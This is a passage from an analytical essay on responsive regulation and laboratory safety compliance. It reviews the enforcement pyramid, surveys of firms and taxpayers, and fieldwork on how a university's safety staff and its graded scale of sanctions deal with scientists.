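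This is a serious limitation in a laboratory. Students and technicians know most about what goes on there, but they depend on the PI for their jobs and references. A union official, or a committee member from outside the university, has less to lose but usually knows less about the lab.

Another addition is what Braithwaite calls networked escalation, in which a weak regulator enlists other organizations to apply pressure it can't apply alone. It was meant for regulators in poor countries that struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. An internal safety office is weak in much the same way, and it could most obviously enlist department heads, funders and outside agencies.

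### Tests on firms

Many agencies have adopted the pyramid. Mary Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, described dozens of examples, from tax offices to mine inspectorates. They did not evaluate these examples, and they found it hard to tell whether an agency had put the principles into practice or merely endorsed them. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) adds that not every scheme with escalating penalties is responsive regulation in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense, which makes it harder to judge the theory by such schemes.

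The most direct test comes from a survey about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Between mid-2004 and mid-2005, Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker sent questionnaires to 2,321 of the largest Australian businesses, including 273 that had been targets of enforcement. They received 999 usable replies, a 43 percent response rate.

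Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tested two versions of the theory, tit for tat and a restorative version that emphasizes repairing harm through dialogue. They used firms' accounts of how they and the regulator had reacted to each other during investigations. They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, they found slight evidence that it improved firms' behavior, but it did not improve their attitudes. Restorative treatment had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behavior.

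The study provides little evidence about how well the pyramid works, because the regulator had rarely used it as the theory describes. But it does suggest that gradual escalation is hard to carry out, even for an agency with far more formal power than a campus safety office.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to ask what firms thought of the regulator. The title refers to Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC until 2003 and was famous for publicizing its cases. Firms rated how likely and severe enforcement was, how sensibly the regulator chose its priorities, how just it was, how far it accommodated firms' circumstances, and how willing it was to change its mind. A statistical procedure sorted 898 firms into three groups, putting firms with similar opinions together. Only 19 percent saw the regulator as both strong and fair, which is how the theory says it should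 appear.

| How firms saw the regulator | Share of firms | Compliance management, compared with the first group | Attitudes, compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening: strong, but unfair and inflexible | 46% | – | – |
| Unthreatening: fair, but weak | 35% | Lower (−0.16) | No better |
| Professional: strong and fair | 19% | About the same (+0.03) | More sense of duty, less game-playing, less resistance |

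The figures in brackets are standardized coefficients, controlling for each firm's size, resources, management style and past dealings with the regulator. "Compliance management" means practical measures to ensure that staff obey the law. Firms that thought the regulator fair but weak took fewer of these measures and did not have better attitudes, which is evidence against relying on persuasion alone.

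Some of the more detailed results don't fit the theory well. Firms that found the regulator accommodating took more compliance measures but were also more inclined to resist it. Firms that thought it willing to change its mind took fewer measures and felt less duty to obey. Firms that saw enforcement as likely and severe felt a stronger duty to obey, although critics of deterrence would expect threats to weaken it.

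The effects were also modest. Opinions of the regulator explained 8 percent of the variation in compliance management. When Parker and Nielsen added the firms' other characteristics, the figure rose to 36 percent, and resources mattered most among those characteristics. The firms supplied all the answers themselves at a single point in time, so conscientious firms may simply think better of regulators. The study also did not count actual violations.

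Reviews of many studies have found mixed results. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) had enough data to calculate average effects for 19 of 40 possible categories of intervention. Most of these effects were towards less offending but were not statistically significant, and a few were towards more. Only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a consistent effect, and only in studies of individuals. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to find that an intervention worked.

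*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later article by the same team, was more encouraging. It used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Laws and punitive sanctions had no significant effect on companies when used alone, and regulatory policy had a significant effect that was inconsistent across types of study. Combinations of interventions consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The article links this finding to responsive regulation and to "pulling levers", a method of deterring gang violence.

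John Braithwaite's website lists the 2016 review as evidence that responsive regulation is effective. That goes further than the review's finding about combined interventions, which need not be applied in sequence. An agency that educates firms and fines them in the same week is combining methods without escalating from one to the other. Braithwaite was more careful in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), where he called the review's conclusions credible within the limits of the data and said further research was needed on what mixture to use and how to combine punishment with persuasion.

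There are also doubts about the review itself. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades systematic reviews, has low confidence in the article by Schell-Busey and colleagues, though it has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues. Two years after the article appeared, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), by the same four researchers, used their own data to argue that pooling results is problematic in a field this loosely defined. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020), a plan by three of them to update the review, still said that scholars and policymakers knew very little about what works.

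The nursing home research in *Responsive Regulation* is based on interviews and observations of inspections in the United States and Australia. It is most useful for showing how persuasion and punishment can support each other. Inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones heard about problems, and in most inspections, someone on the staff tipped them off. The information could then support a penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that people also talk because they hope to avoid punishment themselves, so an agency that never punishes would hear less. Fieldwork like this can show how inspectors learn about problems, but not whether residents were better off as a result.

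### Objections

Many enforcers lack the sanctions in the middle of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged this about agencies whose only real power was to withdraw a licence, and proposed giving them more sanctions. A legislature can do that for an agency, but an internal office has to persuade its own superiors, who may not want a dispute with the faculty. The office can create some mild steps on its own, such as extra inspections, repeat training or a letter to the department head, but anything that takes money or laboratory time away from a PI usually needs someone else's approval.

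The top sanction may also be too severe to use. This problem is worse inside an organization because the employer is harmed too. A university that closes a laboratory loses research and perhaps grant income, and it interrupts the work of students who did nothing wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that one well-chosen case can establish a regulator's reputation for years. They also suggest getting offenders to help with their own punishment. The US securities regulator, for example, persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct. A PI might similarly agree to halt one procedure for two weeks and pay for a review to avoid having the whole laboratory closed for longer.

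Escalation can look unfair because it depends on how people respond as well as on what they did. Two scientists who break the same rule may receive different treatment because one apologized and the other argued. Gezelius thinks tit for tat needs legal and moral ideas of guilt to match, and they don't when the rules punish a mistake that nobody considers blameworthy. Businesses made a related complaint about the ACCC, which one lawyer accused of using "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". But Parker and Nielsen warn that powerful firms can use complaints about procedure to weaken an effective regulator.

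Ayres and Braithwaite's safeguard against unfairness is a right of appeal to independent courts. A scientist's appeal within a university is likely to go to people who work for the same employer, and colleagues will notice if the office is more patient with those who bring in the largest grants. The objection that responsive regulation is unfair is therefore stronger inside an organization, even if the staff are scrupulous.

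Starting with persuasion is also risky where a single failure could kill someone. Under tit for tat, an office loses one round to each person who cheats, so an office that oversees 50 laboratories could have 50 first failures before it had responded to all of them. Each failure in Scholz's example would have meant some extra pollution, but even one might be intolerable in a laboratory that works with explosives or dangerous pathogens.

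The theory partly allows for this. John Braithwaite describes starting low as a presumption, which an enforcer can set aside. An enforcer can also require approval before the dangerous activity begins, much as Australia's drug and vehicle safety regulators could keep a product off the market. Or it can stop an experiment first and then use persuasion to decide how to restart it safely. An internal office may be better placed to do this than a state agency, because it can learn about a project while the scientist is still planning it. But a scientist may experience a precautionary stop as a punishment, as happened with the emptied building at Eastern.

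In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) noted that the pyramid received far more attention than the rest of responsive regulation, even though gradual escalation had proved difficult in practice. He suggested that the pyramid appeals to enforcers because it gives a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they want. In his view, scholars liked having a practical tool that fitted a wider tendency to treat the regulation of capitalism as a technical matter, and so they neglected the political and moral questions that were central to Ayres and Braithwaite's work.

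Regulatory Frontlines offers a simpler explanation, that the book had something for both supporters and opponents of deregulation. The pyramid could still work if either account is true. But if enforcers like it because it leaves decisions to their judgment, its adoption by dozens of agencies is weak evidence that it reduces harm. Mascini's argument probably applies even more strongly in a university, where scientists value their autonomy as much as safety staff do. A method that begins with a conversation between professionals suits both groups, so neither has much reason to ask for proof that it works.

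## How regulated professionals regard those who oversee them

People break the same rule for different reasons, and a response that works for one reason may backfire for another. A responsive enforcer therefore has to judge why someone didn't comply, usually with little evidence.

In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who also devised the enforcement game, offered three explanations, in a classification of firms that Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, describe as well cited. Each explanation calls for a different kind of inspector:

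- Amoral calculators break a rule when they expect to gain more than the penalty would cost them. The inspector should act as a policeman, who finds violations and punishes them.
- Political citizens generally obey the law but refuse to follow rules they consider unreasonable. The inspector should act as a politician, who explains the rule, hears objections and sometimes compromises.
- Organizational incompetents mean to comply but fail, because nobody knew the rule or managed the work properly. The inspector should act as a consultant and show them how.

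### Five postures

Valerie Braithwaite, whose background is in psychology, looks at the stance people take toward the authority itself. She calls this a motivational posture, and in *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities* she treats postures as signals that regulated people send to regulators. She distinguishes five, which Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart (2005), in *The threat of taxation*, measured by asking Australian taxpayers how far they agreed with statements like these:

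- **Commitment**, believing in what the authority is for: "Overall I pay my tax with good will."
- **Capitulation**, accepting the authority and going along with it: the Tax Office will probably cooperate with people who cooperate with it.
- **Resistance**, distrusting the authority and pushing back: "It's important not to let the Tax Office push you around."
- **Disengagement**, no longer caring what the authority wants: I wouldn't lose sleep over failing to do what the Tax Office asks.
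- **Game playing**, treating the rules as material to exploit: "I like the game of finding the grey area of tax law."

Respondents rated each of 29 statements from 1 to 5. The researchers combined commitment, capitulation and resistance into one scale that ran from cooperation to resistance. They combined disengagement and game playing into another, which they called dissociation.

They then compared two groups: 2,605 taxpayers who reported no dispute or debt with the Australian Taxation Office, and 2,292 people who had invested in mass-marketed tax avoidance schemes. The Tax Office had begun a crackdown on these schemes in 1998 and billed the investors for back tax, with interest and penalties, going back up to six years.

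Everyone also rated how fairly the Tax Office behaved, including whether it consulted, trusted and respected taxpayers. The table shows how these ratings related to the two scales. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that people who rated the Tax Office as fairer tended to be less resistant or less dissociated.

| | Resistance | Dissociation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme investors, simple correlation | −0.67 | +0.05 |
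| Scheme investors, other factors held constant | −0.58 | +0.25 |
| Taxpayers without a dispute, simple correlation | −0.72 | −0.10 |
| Taxpayers without a dispute, other factors held constant | −0.57 | +0.20 |

Perceived fairness was associated with much less resistance in both groups. It was also associated with more dissociation, which surprised the researchers, who had expected no relationship. They suggested that people who no longer take an authority seriously may see its fairness as weakness or pretence, but called this speculative.

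The surprising result may come largely from the statistical controls, which included resistance, a factor closely tied to perceived fairness. Controlling for resistance alone raises the investors' figure from +0.05 to about +0.32, calculated from the published correlations. The simple correlations are close to zero, so the safer conclusion is that fair treatment does little to raise or lower dissociation.

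### Why disengagement is harder to answer

A resistant person still wants something the authority can offer, such as an apology, a better explanation or a change in procedure. A disengaged person doesn't regard the authority highly enough to care about its approval or explanations.

Earlier research on nursing homes, which Braithwaite and colleagues summarize, found that directors who had fallen out with inspectors over how an inspection was done usually came round once they had a chance to make changes and get used to the process. Directors who had lost hope in the whole system did not. *Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2018), a study of small businesses in New Zealand, makes the same distinction. Resistance was a grievance about how the authority did its job, while game playing and disengagement involved questioning why the authority existed at all.

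Enforcement might reach disengaged people if fairness doesn't. The scheme investors were less dissociated than other taxpayers (a correlation of −0.30), and Braithwaite and colleagues think this is because a large tax bill makes the Tax Office hard to dismiss. But they had no measurements from before the crackdown. Only 43 percent of the investors they approached took part, and dissociated investors seem unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire.

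Appealing to conscience might also help. Taxpayers who thought cheating was wrong and expected to feel guilty if caught were less dissociated, even with perceived fairness held constant. A safety officer might therefore do better with a disengaged PI by talking about the student who could get hurt than about the rule.

### Threat, obstacle or ally

Taxpayers mostly deal with the Tax Office on their own, whereas a laboratory contains people of very different rank. Gray and Silbey used fieldwork from three settings to study how rank affects the way people view regulators. Gray spent five months as a production worker in a Canadian steel plant and interviewed 158 truck drivers at American truck stops. Silbey's team spent six years at Eastern University and also drew on interviews at other universities.

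One study found that people saw regulators as a threat to their jobs, an obstacle to their work or an ally, depending on their expertise, their autonomy and how often they dealt with regulators. In the laboratories it covered, "regulators" included the university's own compliance staff.

| Position | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | Usual view of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
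| Postdoctoral researchers | High | Medium to high | Low | Obstacle or threat |
| Graduate students | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Any of the three |
| Technicians | Low to high | Low | Low | Threat |
| University safety staff | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |

People who feel threatened try to look compliant. At Eastern, laboratory workers cleaned up so frantically before inspections that they sometimes poured incompatible chemicals into the same waste container, which produced noxious fumes and a few small explosions.

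Professors had little to fear, so they were more likely to find the rules silly. One objected to having to cap every jar, since tightly capped acid can explode, and asked whether capping only 72 of 75 would be a violation. Senior scientists left such matters to their students and avoided calling the compliance staff until there was an accident. This is a serious problem for a safety office because, as Evans and Silbey (2022) point out in *Co-Opting Regulation*, rules for front-line professionals depend on the professionals' willingness to carry them out.

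The professors' view resembles disengagement, though Gray and Silbey did not measure postures. It may be easier to change than a taxpayer's, because many of the scientists who called regulators incompetent had hardly ever met one and had picked up the idea from colleagues, the media and administrators. Gray and Silbey observed that scientists could become more willing to comply when they could restate a rule in scientific terms.

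Contact with regulators seems to improve how professionals regard them, but the evidence doesn't show that contact is the cause. Eastern's safety managers met regularly with the EPA's lawyers while designing the management system, swapped stories with them about arrogant professors, and came to treat the lawyers as allies. The university's own attorney seldom spoke to the EPA's lawyers outside the required reports and remained so hostile that one of them eventually asked, "Am I the enemy?" But the attorney may have kept away because he already distrusted them. Truck drivers met inspectors more often than professors did and still saw them as threats or obstacles.

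Gray and Silbey hypothesize that these views affect compliance. They also warn against using the typology to pick out likely offenders. People with the same job title often saw regulators differently, so an office that assumed every professor was dismissive would misjudge some of them.

### Ethics committees and fair treatment

Gray and Silbey make a similar prediction about the committees that review research on people. Students and novices, who rarely deal with the committee, will tend to see it as a threat. Researchers who deal with a committee that doesn't understand their science will see it as an obstacle, and those who meet a credible member face to face are more likely to see an ally.

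Surveys of scientists suggest that respect matters as well as expertise. *What Scientists Want from Their Research Ethics Committee* (Keith-Spiegel, Koocher and Tabachnick, 2006) asked 886 experienced researchers to rate the importance of 45 descriptions of a committee's conduct. They valued fairness and respectful consideration highly. The ratings don't show whether researchers follow a committee's rules more closely when it treats them this way.

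*Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors* (Martinson, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) reported that scientists who thought rewards or procedures were unfair admitted to more misbehavior. Resentment could lead people to misbehave, but people who misbehave may also look for a grievance to excuse it. The survey covered fairness in scientists' working lives generally, so it offers only indirect support for the idea that a fairer safety office would see fewer violations.

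### One missed deadline, three scientists

If three PIs are each a month late with the annual safety refresher course, the safety office's database has the same entry for all of them.

One researcher is disengaged and deletes the reminders unread because he doesn't think the office has anything to do with his science. Another is resistant. She read the course material, found that it was written for factories, and is annoyed that the office treats her as careless after years without an incident. The third is overloaded. He intends to take the course, but his laboratory manager left in the spring and he has two grant applications due.

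The office could offer practical help, discuss the PI's objections or write to the department head. The theory and the evidence above suggest roughly these results:

| | Help and a new date | A discussion of the course | A letter to the department head |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengaged PI** | Misses the new date too | Has no objection to discuss | May take the course, if the head's opinion matters to him |
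| **Resistant PI** | Feels that nobody listened | Probably takes an improved course | Feels accused and resists more |
| **Overloaded PI** | Takes the course | Loses an hour he didn't have | Is embarrassed and still has no time |

No single response works for all three PIs. Only a letter to the department head is likely to get the disengaged one to comply, but it could damage relations with the two who would have complied without it.

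### Can an office tell them apart?

Even a long questionnaire measures an individual's posture poorly. Researchers score how consistently a set of questions measures one thing from 0 to 1, and they usually want at least 0.7. The resistance scale scored 0.55 and the dissociation scale 0.54. At that level, an individual's result would typically be off by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. An error that large is tolerable when comparing thousands of taxpayers, but it makes the result a poor basis for deciding how to treat one PI. People also mix postures. The New Zealand businesses cooperated in some circumstances and defied the authority in others.

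A safety office has much less information about a PI's attitude than a questionnaire would provide. The resistant PI is the easiest to recognize, because she complains. The disengaged PI and the overloaded one are harder to tell apart, because both ignore emails. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, explains that responsive tax officers consider how serious an offence is and whether the offender is critical of their own conduct and ready to make amends. But apologizing is easy, and a PI who plays games could be very good at it.

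The safety officer will probably learn more by making the offer than by trying to read the person. If the officer proposes a half-hour session in the laboratory the following Tuesday, the overloaded PI will probably accept with relief, the resistant one will argue about the content, and the disengaged one won't reply. This is a practical reason to start at the bottom of the pyramid, since the enforcer can learn part of the diagnosis from the reaction to a friendly, low-effort first step instead of needing it in advance. This causes a delay, which matters little for a refresher course.

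A friendly visit from a regulator has to be what it appears to be. Braithwaite describes research by Vivienne Waller on Australian tax officers who visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check their business registrations and build good relations. The dealers didn't believe this, since the government already had their registration details. The officers weren't sure whether to look for suspicious behavior, and the Tax Office later acted on suspicions from the visits. A safety officer who drops in to ask about a training course and leaves with a list of violations would create the same distrust.

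The Tax Office's treatment of the scheme investors suggests how damaging it can be to misjudge people's motives. It assumed that they were calculators whose main purpose was to avoid tax. The investors, who included teachers and miners, replied that accountants and financial planners had sold them the schemes as legitimate. Most refused to pay, even after the Tax Office cut the interest rate from 13.86 to 5.86 percent in 2001. In February 2002 it acknowledged that many of them had received bad advice, dropped the interest and penalties, and allowed two years for payment. Eighty-seven percent settled. The acknowledgment may have helped, but the offer also halved most people's debts, and the Tax Office won two court cases at about the same time.

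Gray and Silbey describe a smaller misunderstanding at a university. A professor pried up a cracked floor tile in his office, found asbestos and called the safety staff. He then threw them out because he had meetings to hold there, and they decided to seal the office for a week. He concluded that they wanted to punish him and didn't understand what a university was for, while they concluded that he was dangerous and that they needed their full authority. An administrator who knew both sides asked the facilities department to repair the floor instead, which it did within a few hours the next day.

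## How university safety staff win compliance through working relationships

Eastern University expected its safety coordinators to keep laboratories compliant but gave them little power over scientists. The coordinators had to rely on knowing whom to ask, much like the administrator who ended the quarrel over the floor tile. Huising and Silbey, who studied Eastern from 2001 to 2007, call this method relational regulation. It means keeping practice close to the rules through working relationships and local adjustments, without expecting perfect conformity.

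### A new job with few instructions

Eastern had more than 500 laboratories. For about 50 years, separate groups of specialists in radiation, biological hazards, chemicals and general safety had looked after them, each following its own professional standards and reporting to the administration once a year. The EPA's inspection in 1999 upset this arrangement, even though nearly all of the 3,000 violations it found were minor. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, describes laboratories with uncapped chemical bottles, unlabeled waste and students without safety glasses. Negotiations with the EPA began before the inspection and took three years. A federal court recorded the consent decree in June 2001.

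The new management system moved responsibility for daily compliance from the specialists to the scientists and their departments. Each department got a safety coordinator, though some small departments shared one. The coordinators had worked in laboratories and knew something about safety, but had no advanced training in particular hazards. Their job was to inspect laboratories and persuade researchers to fix problems.

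They got little help. Most of the specialists saw them as unqualified interlopers and expected the new system to pass like earlier management fads. Department heads took an interest only after an accident or repeated violations. The official checklist included an item on whether chemicals were stored "appropriately when not in use", but it didn't define appropriate storage and had no rule for whether a bottle left out for five minutes was in use.

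Coordinators couldn't have solved the problem by reading the regulations more closely, because what counted as a clear corridor, for example, depended on the opinion of a city inspector who hadn't arrived yet. A coordinator who admitted not knowing lost face with the scientists, but making up a number risked having the next inspector empty the building.

### What can go down the drain?

Huising and Silbey followed more than 30 compliance questions and identified four practices that the coordinators used to settle them. Their main example began when a researcher asked what could go down a laboratory sink.

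The coordinators started by comparing notes, which Huising and Silbey call "narrating the gap" between the rules and what people do. A senior administrator had set up weekly meetings for them, partly as a confidential place to complain about PIs. Within half an hour of the first meeting, they were working on problems instead, and the meetings continued for several years. They discovered that people had told them contradictory things about drains. One specialist had said that laboratories must sterilize animal waste with bleach, and that blood from certain species could go down the drain but bleach could not.

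The coordinators then asked anyone who might know the answer, whatever that person's job, a practice called "inquiring without constraint". One coordinator's spouse told them a 10 percent bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. Laboratories were soaking blood for anywhere from 1 to 30 minutes, so the coordinators searched the web, went back to the specialists and settled on 20 minutes. Someone also noticed small sinks inside the fume hoods, the ventilated cabinets where scientists handle hazardous materials. Scientists were pouring chemical waste down these sinks because they believed equipment in the basement purified it, a belief one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement".

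The specialists said they didn't know enough about the plumbing to help, but one coordinator had a contact in the facilities department. The coordinators used building plans and several people's recollections to work out why the stories conflicted. Huising and Silbey call this "integrating pluralistic accounts". One building used to have its own treatment plant. Several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to neutralize acid, and pipes ran to them from older buildings nearby. Forty years of renovations had removed some tanks, disconnected some buildings and added small tanks under some sinks.

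The specialists had known some of this and had given each laboratory advice that suited its building, but had not explained why. When scientists moved, they kept their old habits and taught them to newcomers. As a result, a way of disposing of waste that was legal in one building had spread to buildings that did not treat their waste. An inspector who punished one of these scientists would have punished them for following advice that had been correct in a previous building.

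Finally, the coordinators settled on a rule that was good enough, an example of "crafting pragmatic accommodations". A sticker above laboratory sinks now lists 11 categories of substance that may go down the drain, and everything else goes into bottles for a waste contractor. The coordinators planned to agree on exceptions for laboratories with different plumbing. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every laboratory, and that a cautious list would create unnecessary waste to collect. The coordinators accepted both points but thought a simple rule would produce better compliance overall.

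The coordinators probably had the better argument, because a substance missing from their list of permitted substances goes into a bottle, while one missing from a list of forbidden substances could have gone down the drain. But Huising and Silbey don't report what scientists poured away before and after the sticker went up, so the improvement is an inference.

### Letting departments differ

The university made larger accommodations for whole departments. Biology and chemistry occupied adjoining buildings, handled similar hazards and together produced about 70 percent of the hazardous waste on campus. Laboratories' reactions depended mostly on their department, although Silbey's team had expected them to depend on how dangerous the work was and how tightly the PI managed it.

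The biologists considered safety rules a distraction from research. They wanted someone from the central administration to enforce them, since a departmental employee could hardly tell a senior professor that his laboratory was dirty. The chemists, who considered safety part of chemistry, already ran unannounced inspections of their own laboratories twice a year and didn't want "police" who knew less chemistry than they did.

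The university gave each department a coordinator and a partner in the EHS office. It expected the partner to lead in biology and the coordinator to lead in chemistry. Chemistry's first coordinator left within three weeks, unhappy with her lack of authority. The department refused for about six months to use the university's inspection form, which the planners had adapted from the chemists' own. The chemists eventually let the EHS office join one of their two yearly inspections.

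Silbey credits these concessions with getting both departments to accept a system they might otherwise have resisted. Money may have mattered as much, since by her account the departments' initial resistance disappeared when the administration offered to pay for five new coordinators, four of whom went to biology and chemistry.

### Three conditions

Huising and Silbey argue that relational regulation needs outside pressure, unscheduled time and managers who do not micromanage. At Eastern, the coordinators knew that the EPA would return to check compliance with the consent decree, and that city and state inspectors could come before then. They had only three fixed duties: an annual meeting with laboratories' safety representatives, inspections twice a year and a monthly university-wide meeting. This left them time to trace the plumbing. They also argued openly with the heads of the EHS office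 and consulted other universities, hospitals and government agencies as they liked.

The EPA lifted the decree in the seventh year. It acknowledged that the university did not always follow every rule, but was satisfied that the university could now detect lapses and respond to them. This decision is the best evidence that the approach worked, although the staff had prepared carefully for the audit.

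The evidence that all three conditions are necessary is weaker. They were present throughout the study, so it can't show what would have happened without one of them. The three together aren't sufficient, because a few coordinators in the same circumstances never joined the group's work, and some of them left within months.

### Authority from routine chores

Two groups of specialists at Eastern provide a better comparison. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) examines the health physicists, who oversaw radioactive materials, and the biosafety officers, who oversaw biological ones. The two groups had similar qualifications and legal duties, and 71 laboratories dealt with both. But the health physicists did their own routine chores, such as collecting waste, delivering supplies and wiping floors to test for contamination. The biosafety officers concentrated on expert advice and left the chores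 to contractors and the laboratories. These habits came from the preferences of each group's founders.

| | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in the laboratory | At least every two weeks | Mainly annual inspections and training |
| Needles and other sharp waste in the wrong container | Spoke to the researcher on the spot and retrained the laboratory within a week | Issued reprimands through the annual inspection |
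| Researchers who hated keeping laboratory doors closed | Listened, sympathized and kept checking | Did not know that they were unhappy |
| Complaints settled inside the laboratory | 7 of 7 | 2 of 13 |

The chores gave the health physicists a reason to visit laboratories. One with 40 years' experience paid more attention to laboratories where people looked tense, because scientists close to a major result make mistakes. The health physicists also did favors. When a demanding professor lost space during renovations, they lent him their laboratory and moved his refrigerators. In return, he gave them information about the faculty that they found invaluable.

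None of this gave the health physicists high status. A faculty member once introduced one of them to his laboratory by saying, "he is here to tell you about some bullshit." But researchers generally complained to them in person, and the health physicists dealt with the complaints there.

Complaints about the biosafety officers reached managers, who were looking for ways to bring the specialists' work into the new system. The managers made the officers write down their procedures, which allowed departments to take over much of the oversight. They also gave the health physicists responsibility for disposing of biological sharps, along with extra money and staff. When the officers admitted that no regulation required closed doors in laboratories at the second of four biosafety levels, the university dropped the rule.

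Frequent visits also help with turnover, because visiting every two weeks instead of once a year greatly shortens the rounds in Scholz's model. Closer monitoring can cause resentment, but the health physicists may have avoided this because the person who checked the laboratory also took away its waste.

Huising measured authority rather than safety. The two groups' records showed no difference in accidents or failures before the management system arrived. The study also compared only two groups, so another difference between them could explain part of the result, although Huising argues that their materials posed comparable risks.

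### Is it responsive regulation?

Huising and Silbey call the coordinators' approach a form of responsive regulation, and it does resemble the base of the enforcement pyramid. But in the drain case the coordinators were responding mainly to old pipes and contradictory advice, not to how the scientists behaved towards them. The scientists would have complied if they had known how, so the coordinators were acting, in Kagan and Scholz's terms, as consultants.

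The health physicists came closer to what responsive regulation theory describes. They learned which researchers they had to threaten and which they only needed to tease in front of colleagues, and they reacted differently to a single lapse than to a pattern of lapses. They could also make their help conditional. When the biology department was planning to move several laboratories, one physicist offered to move all the radioactive material if the scientists stopped using it two days beforehand. If they couldn't promise that, he said, "then we have an issue."

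It is less clear what either group could do about a scientist who kept refusing to comply. Huising and Silbey saw coordinators challenge the heads of the EHS office but never saw them appeal to the university's senior administrators. Using data from laboratory inspections, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey argue in *Rank Has Its Privileges* (2022) that PIs with higher status do not respond to inspectors' feedback, so their violations persist. Good relationships may therefore work least well on the people who are freest to ignore a rule. Eastern had a written scale of sanctions for such cases, but using it required the cooperation of people above the coordinators.

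### Objections

Eastern was an elite university with a large endowment and an administration that believed in the project. Silbey calls it an outlier, useful for learning how compliance can come about but not how often it does. The National Research Council found that responsibility for safety was unclear across academic research, so other universities have Eastern's problem but may lack its money and commitment.

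Research on other organizations gives the approach partial support. In *Accountability infrastructures*, Huising and Silbey (2021) reviewed studies of compliance inside organizations and found ample evidence that staff investigate problems by talking them through, but little evidence that they openly describe local variations or experiments. They attribute this to managers and outsiders, who expect a single, stable account of how the organization follows the rules. Staff elsewhere may be making the same kinds of adjustments as Eastern's coordinators and keeping quiet about them.

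Keeping quiet is risky, because managers can't protect work they don't know about. Eastern's senior administrators noticed that some coordinators were exceptionally good, but they credited individual talent and overlooked the group's shared work. An administrator looking for savings might see only employees with three fixed duties and a lot of free time, or a health physicist with a doctorate carrying waste that a contractor could collect for less.

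The most serious objection is that "close to compliant" can become an excuse for tolerating hazards. The door rule shows how this could happen. The university dropped it because researchers disliked it and no law required it, but neither reason establishes that open doors were safe. The researchers argued that opening doors with chemicals in their hands made spills more likely, but Huising describes no test of this claim. The sticker, by contrast, was stricter than some buildings needed. Accommodation can therefore make practice looser or stricter, and it should be judged by whether the result still serves the rule's purpose.

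An informal arrangement is hard to check when only the people who made it know about it. One health physicist explained that if you fix a problem inside the laboratory, "there is no record" and you keep a good relationship with the researchers. In one such case, a researcher had thrown a contaminated needle into the trash without a protective container, and managers never heard about it. If the same thing happened in five laboratories, nobody outside the health physicists' group would see a pattern. At a meeting that Huising and Silbey observed, a participant worried that one person could get five oral warnings from five different people and never have to fix the problem. Recording the hazard and the repair without the researcher's name would reveal patterns across laboratories with little loss of trust, but it would not identify the repeat offender.

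## A university's written scale of sanctions and the scientists it does not reach

The EPA's consent decree required Eastern to write down what would happen to people who broke the rules. After a year, the university had two pages of guidelines. The final version was twelve pages long and took hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's attorney, the safety staff, and the faculty and laboratory managers. Huising and Silbey, who followed the meetings, rank the guidelines among the three most contentious parts of the management system.

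### Three grades of incident

| Grade | What counts | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unintentional, isolated lapse that causes no harm and no immediate risk | A discussion or an oral warning; help from the department's safety committee or coordinator; retraining or a new written procedure |
| Moderately serious | An unintentional failure that recurs or spreads to a limited extent, or an isolated incident that causes no significant harm but some immediate risk | An oral or written warning; a review by peers; a written plan from a supervisor; a halt to the activity until the plan is ready or complete |
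| Very serious | A persistent or extensive failure, or an isolated incident that is intentional, does significant harm or poses a significant immediate risk | Peer review; a written plan; an appearance before a university-wide committee; limits on buying or using regulated materials; loss of the laboratory's authorization; suspension of funds; closure; personnel action up to dismissal |

The drafters added the principle that there is "no 'mandatory sentence' for any incident". The department's safety committee decides on the grade, considering the actual or possible harm to people, the environment, the buildings and the university's reputation, and whether the act was deliberate. Eastern expected each department to build up its own "common law" of past decisions, while the EHS office tried to keep departments consistent with one another.

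The scale resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the reasons for escalation differ. A firm moves up the pyramid by refusing to cooperate, whereas a scientist at Eastern reaches the higher grades mainly by doing something dangerous or deliberate, and one deliberate act is enough for the highest. Only repetition works as it does in the pyramid, since a small lapse that keeps recurring becomes moderately serious and eventually very serious. This responsive part of the scale works only if somebody notices the repetition.

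### What the negotiators left out

Over dozens of meetings, the definitions changed by only one word, from "event" to "incident", while people argued about what should follow from them. Scientists and their representatives feared that a database would add up small mistakes and automatically turn them into a serious case. One professor warned against becoming "hygiene police". The vice president for research and a safety manager discussed whether a coffee cup in a laboratory's trash can was as bad as a half-drunk coffee on the counter. But clutter was not always trivial. A facilities coordinator recalled a motor that had melted and dripped hot plastic inches from some packing material.

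The negotiators agreed to keep no written record of a minor incident unless an official inspection found it. The safety representatives' weekly checks stay out of the database, so a laboratory could have about 50 unrecorded checks and two recorded official inspections a year.

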